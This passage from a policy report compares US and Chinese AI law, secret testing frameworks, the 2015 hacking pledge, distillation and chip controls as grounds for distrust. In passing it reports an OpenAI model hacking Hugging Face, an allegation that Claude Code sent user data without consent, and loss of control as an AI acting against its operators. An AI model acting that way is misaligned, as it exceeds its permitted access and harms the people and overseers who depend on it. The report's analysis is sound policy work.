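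European governments have abused such exceptions before. Verfassungsblog cites the spyware Pegasus, which several of these governments used while invoking national security. In Poland, the prosecutor general told parliament in April 2024 that the authorities had used it against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. He could disclose this because voters had since replaced the government.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security, provided the activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. Several governments that object to exemptions in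 Chinese law have thus accepted a similar one in an international agreement on AI.

Verfassungsblog notes that other human rights treaties still bind these states, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. A Polish citizen can use that convention to complain about surveillance, but it would be of little use to a Chinese official who wanted to know how a European intelligence service was using AI.

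### American and British duties to assist

The closest American counterpart to the duty to assist in China's National Intelligence Law is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States for up to a year at a time. They can direct a communications provider to give the government "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect the messages, and to keep the collection secret. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

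A company whose chatbot stores users' conversations probably counts as a provider under section 702. But that section, unlike the Chinese law, is limited to collecting communications, so it would give an agency little basis for demanding a model's weights or asking engineers to remove its safeguards.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data for criminal investigations from companies under American jurisdiction, wherever the data is stored, according to the South China Morning Post. China has promised in its Global Initiative on Data Security not to make Chinese companies hand over data they collect abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *China's New Data Security Regulation*. The declared American position on data abroad is therefore more assertive, though China's promise is a diplomatic statement that a company could not easily enforce.

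Two other legal powers come even closer to the secrecy of the Chinese law. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records without a judge's approval, and can usually forbid the company to disclose the demand. In Britain, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means to hand over data and forbids it to reveal the notice's existence.

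| Power | What an agency can demand | A judge's role beforehand | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | "Necessary" support, which the law does not define | None in the text | Complaint to the "relevant authorities" |
| US: section 702 | Messages of foreigners abroad, and help in collecting them | Approves general rules each year, but not each target | Petition to a secret court |
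| US: CLOUD Act | Data a provider controls, wherever it is stored | Issues a warrant for the contents of messages | Motion in an ordinary court |
| US: national security letter | Certain customer records | None | Petition to a federal court |
| UK: technical capability notice | A lasting ability to hand over data | Reviews the minister's decision | Official review, or a special tribunal |

In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because section 702 gave foreigners too little protection. Ireland's regulator used similar reasoning about Chinese law when it fined TikTok in 2025. The EU has no such arrangement with China, but it approved a replacement with the United States in 2023, after President Biden created a new body to hear Europeans' complaints.

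American courts have not settled whether officials can make a company weaken its own product. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and contested the order, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone. An AI developer ordered to remove a model's safeguards could make much the same arguments.

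### The unpublished American testing framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is the main American instrument for testing frontier models before release. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create classified tests of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework for examining new models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic surveillance abroad, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

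Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer that takes part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users it selects with the government. The order also rules out any compulsory licence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, before the May draft, but that the order forbids that approach.

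The White House completed the framework around 1 August and does not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily and does not restrict open models after their release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons, including its complaint that the government has never explained the framework's legal basis. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked for its publication.

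The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about the request in September but then declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director listed 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. One is the seven-page framework. Another is a draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access.

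The office argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and cited business confidentiality and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) found no court ruling on these arguments as of 6 November.

Lawyers and campaigners doubt that the framework is as voluntary as it sounds. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but backed by substantial official machinery. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls it a "secret, de facto licensing system". The think tank, which often opposes the Trump administration, notes that the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled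 release of GPT-5.6. Companies may not feel free to decline after these interventions.

Suppose the United States promised China that it would use this framework to ensure that no powerful American model went on sale untested. A Chinese official could learn from the executive order that participation is voluntary, but could not find out which companies take part, what the tests cover or what happens to a model that does badly. In this respect, the framework gives a foreign government less information than China's 2023 measures, which have large gaps that anyone can find by reading them. Other American rules are public, such as an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028.

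### Who can check an exemption?

The usual response to these comparisons is that Western governments are held accountable when they use a security exemption. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, argued in *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) that the Chinese Communist Party uses law "to wield power, not constrain it" and sets legal procedure aside when it gets in the way. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) similarly concluded that the Chinese government has a unique ability, both legal and extra-legal, to make companies comply.

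This argument rests mainly on the Party's position above the state. Since 2018, China's constitution has described Party leadership as the defining feature of the country's system. The armed forces and the courts both answer to the Party. In 2017, Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to resist judicial independence as a false Western idea. According to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the National Intelligence Law makes clear that the intelligence agencies support Party rule. If a Chinese AI company thought an agency had exceeded its powers, its complaint would go to officials who answer to the same leaders as the agency.

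An American company has better options than a Chinese one. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic sued, and FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that in August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless". According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge found no credible threat behind the label and concluded that the government was retaliating for the company's public criticism. Higher courts can overturn a district court's ruling like this one, but no Chinese AI company is known to have won a comparable case against its own defence establishment.

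American oversight of secret programmes is much weaker than that case suggests. The court that supervises section 702 meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 its judges received more than 33,900 applications for individual surveillance warrants and rejected 11, although judges also required changes to some applications before approving them. Yahoo challenged directives under the law that preceded section 702 and lost in 2008, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not see most of the case papers until 2014.

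The same secret court did find in 2011 that one NSA programme had violated the constitution by collecting tens of thousands of purely American messages a year. The government changed the programme but published the ruling only in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, a contractor, began leaking NSA documents to journalists. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the board that reviews surveillance programmes for their effect on privacy, which left the board unable to take formal decisions.

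These examples show that American abuses tend to become public eventually, but often after years and sometimes only because an employee broke the law. The examples also mostly concern the rights of Americans. An American judge is unlikely to hear a complaint from the Chinese government that the Pentagon has broken a promise about AI, and the members of Congress who know about classified programmes have no duty to tell Beijing. The difference in oversight between the two countries is therefore large for a citizen or a company, but smaller for a foreign government trying to learn about a secret military system. A free press and public budget hearings still give China more information about American forces than the United States gets about Chinese forces.

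*Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (2025), a law review article based on interviews, argues that China passes security laws when it could act without them because the laws serve as signals. It also argues that many of them closely resemble American laws on export controls, sanctions and foreign investment. If so, other governments could learn something about Beijing's intentions from a published Chinese rule on AI, even though the rule could not stop the Party's leaders from changing course.

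### Could the Chinese state compel a company?

People who cite Chinese law to argue against an AI agreement often treat three claims as one: that the state could compel a company to help it, that it could exempt itself from its own rules, and that it would break its word. Each claim requires different evidence, which for compulsion is the text of the law, the penalties for refusing, and what happens to companies that do refuse.

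Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires. Jeremy Daum, who founded the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that it is "far from clear" that the article was meant to make people take an active part in gathering intelligence. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law's penalties are for obstructing intelligence work, which may not include declining to help. Daum also thinks the article's phrase "in accordance with the law" could make it subject to limits in other statutes, such as the one on personal information. The law never defines intelligence, but Daum thinks the best sign of what the drafters had in mind is Article 11, which concerns foreign-linked conduct that harms China's security.

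Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University similarly wrote that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Tanner instead reads the law as shifting citizens' duties from defending against foreign spies to helping China spy. NCSC (2023), a notice from the American counterintelligence centre, warned that Chinese security laws may compel even the Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist.

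The Chinese government says that the duty to assist intelligence work has limits. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that organisations and citizens must help but that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad, the Financial Times reported. Huawei had already commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the intelligence law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, working from an English translation, concluded in 2019 that overseas subsidiaries could be subject to it.

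Huawei also had Clifford Chance, a London law firm, review the Zhong Lun opinion. Clifford Chance generally agreed with it, according to Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University whose account appears in Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But the review included a disclaimer, noted in Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, that it was not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies, so it is poor support for Huawei's case.

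Clarke found the Zhong Lun opinion unconvincing. In the passages that the blog post *Huawei* reproduces, Clarke argues that the Chinese government faces no effective legal limits and can also put pressure on a company without prosecuting it. For instance, it could hold up a licence or cancel a public contract. If Clarke is right, a narrow reading of Article 7 would offer a company little protection.

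Daum and Clarke disagree less than they first appear to. Daum defends a narrow reading of Article 7 but accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the statute says. The claim that the state could compel a Chinese AI developer to cooperate is therefore well supported, though more by the state's power over companies than by the wording of Article 7. The disagreement about foreign subsidiaries also matters less for AI than it did for Huawei's equipment abroad, since the leading Chinese developers do most of their work in China.

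### Could the state exempt itself?

The evidence here is the wording of the promise, the domestic law that carries it out, and the rules on who can change that law. China clearly could exempt itself, and so could the United States and EU members.

The US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar exemption. The convention, which bans chemical weapons, allows international inspectors to visit a facility at short notice if another member suspects a breach. The law, which Congress passed in 1998, lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility on national security grounds, although the convention gives its members no such right.

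Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. A treaty on AI that named the armed forces and the intelligence services would therefore bind China under international law even if every Chinese AI statute left them out. The American and Chinese statements on AI so far do not appear to be treaties, so this rule would not apply to them directly, but the two governments could still name the bodies they mean. There was little need to do so in the 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, because only the armed forces could carry out a launch.

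### Would the state break an agreement?

One can judge whether a government would break its word by how it has behaved under similar agreements, what it would gain by cheating, and how likely the other side would be to notice. Domestic law provides little evidence about any of these. Despite Congress's 1998 exemption, the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, although it missed the final deadline by eleven years. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme to make them. It needed no exemption to do so, and the convention provided no inspections that might have caught it.

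Open courts do not guarantee compliance either. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated a treaty on consular relations because police had not told arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. It ordered American courts to review the cases. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that this judgment did not bind the state of Texas, which executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August without the review. The breach was public, but neither the courts nor Congress prevented it.

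How much American negotiators should worry about Chinese security law therefore depends on what China promises. If an agreement relied on test reports from Chinese companies, the state's power over those companies would be a serious weakness, because an agency could order a company to alter a report and forbid its staff to mention it. But the National Intelligence Law adds almost nothing to the risk of relying on a promise about how the Chinese army uses AI.

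## Why does each government doubt the other's promises?

A rival's past conduct can tell officials more than its laws about whether it will keep its word. American officials point above all to China's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking, which they say it later broke. Chinese officials complain about American limits on chips and AI models, and many people in Beijing think American talk of safety hides an attempt to hold China back. Each complaint has some basis. The 2015 promise was vague and nobody had the authority to rule on a breach, but part of the Chinese state may have ignored it from the start. The United States has not broken any published promise to China about AI, but it has left several international agreements after a change of president, and it tightened its chip controls three days before a summit.

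### The 2015 promise on hacking

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies, the first such case against employees of a foreign government. By September 2015 newspapers were reporting that President Barack Obama was also preparing economic sanctions. Xi Jinping made a state visit that month, and on September 25 the two presidents announced an agreement. In the White House's published text, each government promised not to carry out or "knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The promise covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if the thief intends to give companies or industries a competitive advantage.

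Whether a break-in violated the promise therefore depended on its purpose. A state hacker who copied navigation software from an American company would violate it if the software was for a Chinese manufacturer, but not if it was for the Chinese navy. The company would see the same break-in either way. Both governments wanted to remain free to spy for military and political purposes. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 had shown the United States doing so on a huge scale. The word "knowingly" created a second loophole, because a government could say it had not known what a hacker was doing.

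The two governments also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime twice a year and to open a hotline for problems with requests for help. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, was to take part in the dialogue. The agreement did not provide for inspections or appoint anyone to decide whether a country had broken the promise. Obama was wary from the first day, asking "are words followed by actions?" as he stood next to Xi, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

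### Did the hacking stop?

Nine months later, security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping the promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Their main evidence was a finding by FireEye, an American security company, that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen by 90% in two years.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their agreement, which makes the promise look less important. It dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected that someone in China may have arranged the second drop to avoid embarrassment.

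FireEye offered three explanations for the longer decline:

- Xi was bringing military hackers under central command, while his campaign against corruption punished officials who used state resources for their own ends.
- Researchers had exposed Chinese operations in public, starting with FireEye's own report on an army hacking unit in February 2013.
- The American government had begun to bring charges and threaten sanctions.

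Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) also raised the possibility that the hackers had become better at avoiding detection. FireEye's figures cannot rule this out, because they come largely from its own customers' networks. A group that changed its methods or moved to other targets could disappear from the count. FireEye had little commercial reason to exaggerate a fall in hacking, although the fall did give it an excuse for disappointing sales. The company cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, and partly blamed smaller and shorter attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

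The hacking did not stop altogether. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 China-based groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group spent August 2015 to March 2016 inside an American technology company, where it collected data about navigation software. FireEye could not tell whether cases like this broke the promise, because such data "could equally serve military, security, and economic ends". It also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups, which included contractors, patriotic volunteers and probably some criminals.

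American officials had become much more certain by 2018. In March, the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies for commercial information despite the agreement, Asia Times reported. In November, the office said that the theft had grown in "frequency and sophistication" since then, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. These findings deserve some caution because the office had a reason to find a breach: President Donald Trump used its investigation to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that the State Department was less definite in July, when it would say only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment.

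The most detailed accusation came on 20 December 2018, when U.S. prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking as members of a group called APT10. The group allegedly broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach the firms' clients in at least a dozen countries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two men hacked from about 2006 to 2018 and worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. If so, the hacking continued through 2015 with the help of a ministry that was supposed to help prevent it.

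Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said that this activity violated the 2015 commitment. In his speech, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, he argued for intent on the grounds that many of the victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had picked for promotion. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but some of those industries, such as aerospace, also matter to the armed forces. Rosenstein reminded listeners that the law presumed the two defendants innocent, and no trial is known to have followed. On the same day, two cabinet members, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), wrote more cautiously in *Joint Statement* that the United States was "concerned that this activity violates" the commitment.

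British Foreign Secretary Jeremy Hunt said the hacking went against promises China had made to Britain and to the G20 group of large economies in 2015, according to SecurityWeek.

China denied all the charges, and China Daily quoted Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that its government had "never in any way participated in or supported" the theft of commercial secrets. She accused the United States of running large cyber-espionage operations against foreign governments, companies and individuals. Her accusation helps explain why Chinese officials would not accept an American ruling on the charges, though it does not answer them. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI safety, calls the 2015 agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" and argues that neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

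Many American officials see 2015 as part of a longer pattern. According to a fact sheet on the trade investigation, reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, China has committed at least eight times since 2010 to stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology. That count comes from one party to the dispute, and China would not accept it. But an American negotiator who believes it will start by assuming that China would not keep a promise about AI either.

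### The distillation dispute

Distillation has revived the American suspicion that China gets ahead by taking other people's work. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is not in itself illegal, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

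In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. Many people in China dismissed this as hypocrisy, according to bedwards's blog post *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. White House officials made a similar charge after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the first session of the new AI dialogue, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

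Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique when it came up in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Chinese state media have also questioned the accusers' motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) argued in June that Anthropic wanted harsher restrictions to weaken its rivals and sell more abroad. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on cheaper Chinese models, which is a good reason to ask for its evidence but does not make the accusation false.

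An outsider would find the accusation hard to check, because the company that runs an American model holds the records of who sent it which questions, and the Chinese developer knows what it trained on. The effect of distillation is also disputed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

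China has made no public promise about distillation, and the 2015 agreement probably does not apply. That agreement covers theft that a government carries out or knowingly supports, while the agencies accused companies. It also protects confidential information, and the answers an AI company sells to its customers are probably not confidential. An American official can still see distillation as a sign of what China would do under an AI agreement, but it is stronger evidence of how Chinese companies behave, and of whether Beijing is willing to restrain them, than of whether Beijing keeps its word.

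### Chip controls and the Shenzhen summit

The longest-running Chinese complaint is about chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI training chips to China. Chinese companies could get around this by renting time on the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule on advanced chips, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Under the rule, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power from these chips to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to ship the chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China.

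The Commerce Department published the rule just as Trump was leaving for the Shenzhen summit. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes threats or takes action over technology before such meetings. It also attributes the rule to domestic pressure on the department, after journalists reported that it was ignoring the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The rule may have been more a response to that scandal than to the summit, but this gave Chinese officials little reason to feel reassured.

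The next day, two Chinese ministries accused the United States of going back on what the leaders had agreed. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry had made similar complaints of abuse and discrimination in June, when the United States closed other gaps in its controls, but its statement in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) did not mention a consensus.

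Neither ministry said which understanding the rule had broken. The published accounts of the 2026 summits contain no American promise to leave chip controls unchanged. The ministries may have meant the leaders' general commitment to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which China reads as a doctrine for the whole relationship and the United States does not. If so, the Chinese charge has the same weakness as the American charge about hacking, because each depends on a meaning that the other government never accepted.

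China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who says officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the Trump administration for the latest restrictions. On this view, Trump is still worth dealing with, and China should work with the friendlier members of his team. This fits the facts only partly, because the Commerce Department said that the National Security Council, which the president chairs, directed the rule's release and wrote it with the Treasury. Chinese negotiators are therefore discussing AI safety with Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department helped write the rule they most resent.

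American companies have similar worries about Chinese export controls. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where chip makers and other manufacturers need these minerals. It later suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire in late November.

### The Glasswing exclusion

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It did not release the model to the public but set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. By July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries, but no Chinese institution, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

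A Chinese bank benefits from Glasswing if it uses the same software as a member, because the repairs usually reach every user, but it gains nothing for software that only Chinese companies make or use. An American company holds a tool that could find weaknesses in that software, and the American government helps decide who may use the tool. The government later lifted its June export controls on Fable but kept the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users.

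The exclusion broke no promise, and the American reasons for it are easy to understand. Attackers can also use a tool that finds weaknesses for defenders, and nobody could be sure that a Chinese bank would keep it from the Ministry of State Security. Chinese companies have since done something similar. MiniMax, for example, planned to reserve the strongest capabilities of its M4 model for approved Chinese institutions. But when American officials say that AI hacking threatens everyone, Chinese officials can reply that the best protection went to America's friends. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access off the agenda because granting it has become "politically radioactive" in the United States, a phrase they borrow from the analyst Paul Triolo.

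### Agreements the United States has left

Chinese officials also have reason to wonder how long an American promise will last. In September 2016, Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris climate agreement at a ceremony in Hangzhou. Nine months later, Trump announced that the United States would leave. President Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025.

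China also helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In 2019 he withdrew from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, this time because Russia had violated it.

The United States was allowed to leave each of these agreements. The Paris agreement and the missile treaty let members withdraw after giving notice, and the Iran deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty. The American and Chinese statements on AI are also political commitments, so a future president could drop them just as easily. It is hard to know how much this matters to Beijing, because neither the conditions that Chinese state media set for the AI talks nor the ministries' November statements mention it. Still, a government that had watched the United States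 leave and rejoin the Paris agreement would be cautious about giving up something permanent in return for an American assurance.

### Does safety talk hide containment?

A broader suspicion underlies the separate complaints. According to Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, many in China see the American-led approach to AI as a closed club and believe its talk of security hides an intention to contain China. Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also thinks the two countries understand trust differently. Western governments tend to build trust gradually through rules and transparency, while Chinese officials more often think it must exist before cooperation starts. That would make early agreements harder, since Chinese officials may refuse the steps that Americans offer to build trust.

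China has some grounds for suspicion. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants safety agreements that put "some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead. In May 2026 Anthropic, which speaks about safety more than most AI companies, published a paper urging the US government to do more to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticised the paper for resting on unfounded assumptions.

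There is also good evidence that American concern about AI safety is not just a way to hold China back. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development, which would limit their own employers. According to the Center for American Progress, the government considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but took no steps after American technology companies objected. It also exempted those models from its framework for reviewing new models, and it restricted Anthropic's models first.

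Some Americans want to reduce the risks of AI, some want to stay ahead of China, and many want both. The same proposal can serve either purpose. American negotiators might ask for limits on releasing open-weight models because they worry about criminals removing the safeguards. But Chinese companies rely on open release to win users around the world, so the limits would also hurt them commercially. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see such a request as an indirect attempt to restrain it, and they advise the United States against making one.

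### Two Chinese conditions for the September talks

On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the first session of the dialogue, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian published two conditions for serious talks about AI. The account belongs to the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) and often signals official thinking, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

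The first condition was that all the participants jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". The Center for American Progress thinks any serious discussion would have to start there, and recommends agreeing on a narrow definition first and widening it later. Some cases would be easy to classify. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is a security threat, while a cheap Chinese chatbot that takes customers from an American one is competition. Chips are much harder to classify, because a company can use the same ones to train a shopping assistant or a hacking tool.

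The American chip rule of November exempted systems that online retailers and social media companies use, on the grounds that these systems pose less of a threat to national security. But the United States decided on its own what to exempt, and it treated the training of Chinese AI models as a security concern.

The second condition was that the United States prove that its rules bind its own companies. Most of the post was about Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) repeated an allegation by China's industry ministry that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could send information about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. It then asked whether the United States should first investigate its own companies, publish the purpose and rules of "their identification mechanisms", and submit them to outside audits before telling China to restrict its models.

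The Center for American Progress considers this condition "mostly already achieved". Its best argument is that American rules currently restrict American models more than they restrict Chinese ones. It also lists several developments that match the three demands to varying degrees.

- **Investigations:** State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the federal government was doing so. Since then, the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). This demand is largely met.
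- **Publishing the rules:** The think tank took this to mean the government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models, and predicted that the secrecy could not last. The government has since refused to release it. The post's complaint about Claude Code suggests that "identification mechanisms" may instead mean the ways Anthropic identifies its users, in which case publishing the framework would not satisfy the demand anyway.
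- **Outside audits:** The think tank cites the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, but these depend on one state.

"Partly achieved" would be a fairer description. The United States can show that it restricts its own companies, but it has not shown China the rules it uses to do so.

China did not insist on either condition before talking. When the first session took place in September, the two governments had not agreed on a definition of a security threat, and the American framework was still secret. The post may have been a bargaining position or a warning about what China would raise in the talks.

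### Bad faith, vague terms or no enforcement?

The five disputes differ in whether a government had promised anything and in what prevents anyone from settling them.

| Complaint | Had the other government made a promise? | Why the dispute is hard to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hacking for trade secrets | Yes, in 2015 | It depends on intent, and nobody could rule on it |
| Distillation | No public promise | The evidence belongs to the companies |
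| American chip controls | No published promise, though China cites a "consensus" | The consensus has no public text on chips |
| Exclusion from Glasswing | No | The facts are clear, but the two sides disagree about fairness |
| American withdrawals | Yes | The facts are clear, and the agreements allowed withdrawal or were not legally binding |

Only the hacking case could show that a government secretly broke a promise to the other about its own conduct. The evidence of bad faith is serious but incomplete. If the APT10 charges are accurate, Ministry of State Security officials were helping to steal business secrets before, during and after the agreement, and the ministry can hardly claim that it did not know about its own operations. But the charges do not show that Xi knew, or that he meant to break the promise when he made it. A regional bureau may have carried on without asking him. That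 possibility is almost as worrying for a foreign government, because every bureau of the security services would also have to follow a promise about AI.

Vague wording made the problem worse. Without the test of intent, the United States would have needed to prove only that the Chinese state had taken a company's secrets. But a promise without that test would also have ruled out spying for national security, which neither government would probably have accepted. An AI promise that depends on purpose, such as a ban on developing models for "malicious" use, would have the same flaw. A promise to do something visible, such as telling the other government before a certain kind of test, would be easier to judge.

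No court or inspector could enforce the 2015 promise, but the United States could bring charges and threaten sanctions. FireEye thought that these measures may have led Beijing to reconsider how it used hacking. Break-ins began to decline around the time of the first charges, before the promise was made. Other changes in China happened in the same period, so the charges may not have caused the decline. Even so, the record gives more support to the idea that China responds to pressure than to the idea that it never changes its behaviour.

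American officials mostly worry that China would cheat in secret, while Chinese officials mostly worry about things the United States does openly, such as leaving an agreement or using a safety rule to protect its lead. Better inspections could ease the American worry but would do much less for the Chinese one, because a US withdrawal or a new chip rule would already be public.

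## Where do the two governments' positions on AI risk overlap?

The two governments share some goals on AI, which leaves room for an agreement that distrust could block. Both say they want to keep dangerous AI tools away from criminals and terrorists, protect power grids and banks from hackers who use AI, and keep people in charge of weapons. Their positions overlap less on loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop it. The governments also use some of the same words to mean different things. Even if they trusted each other, they would still disagree about the United Nations, free speech and open-weight models.

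### Comparing the documents

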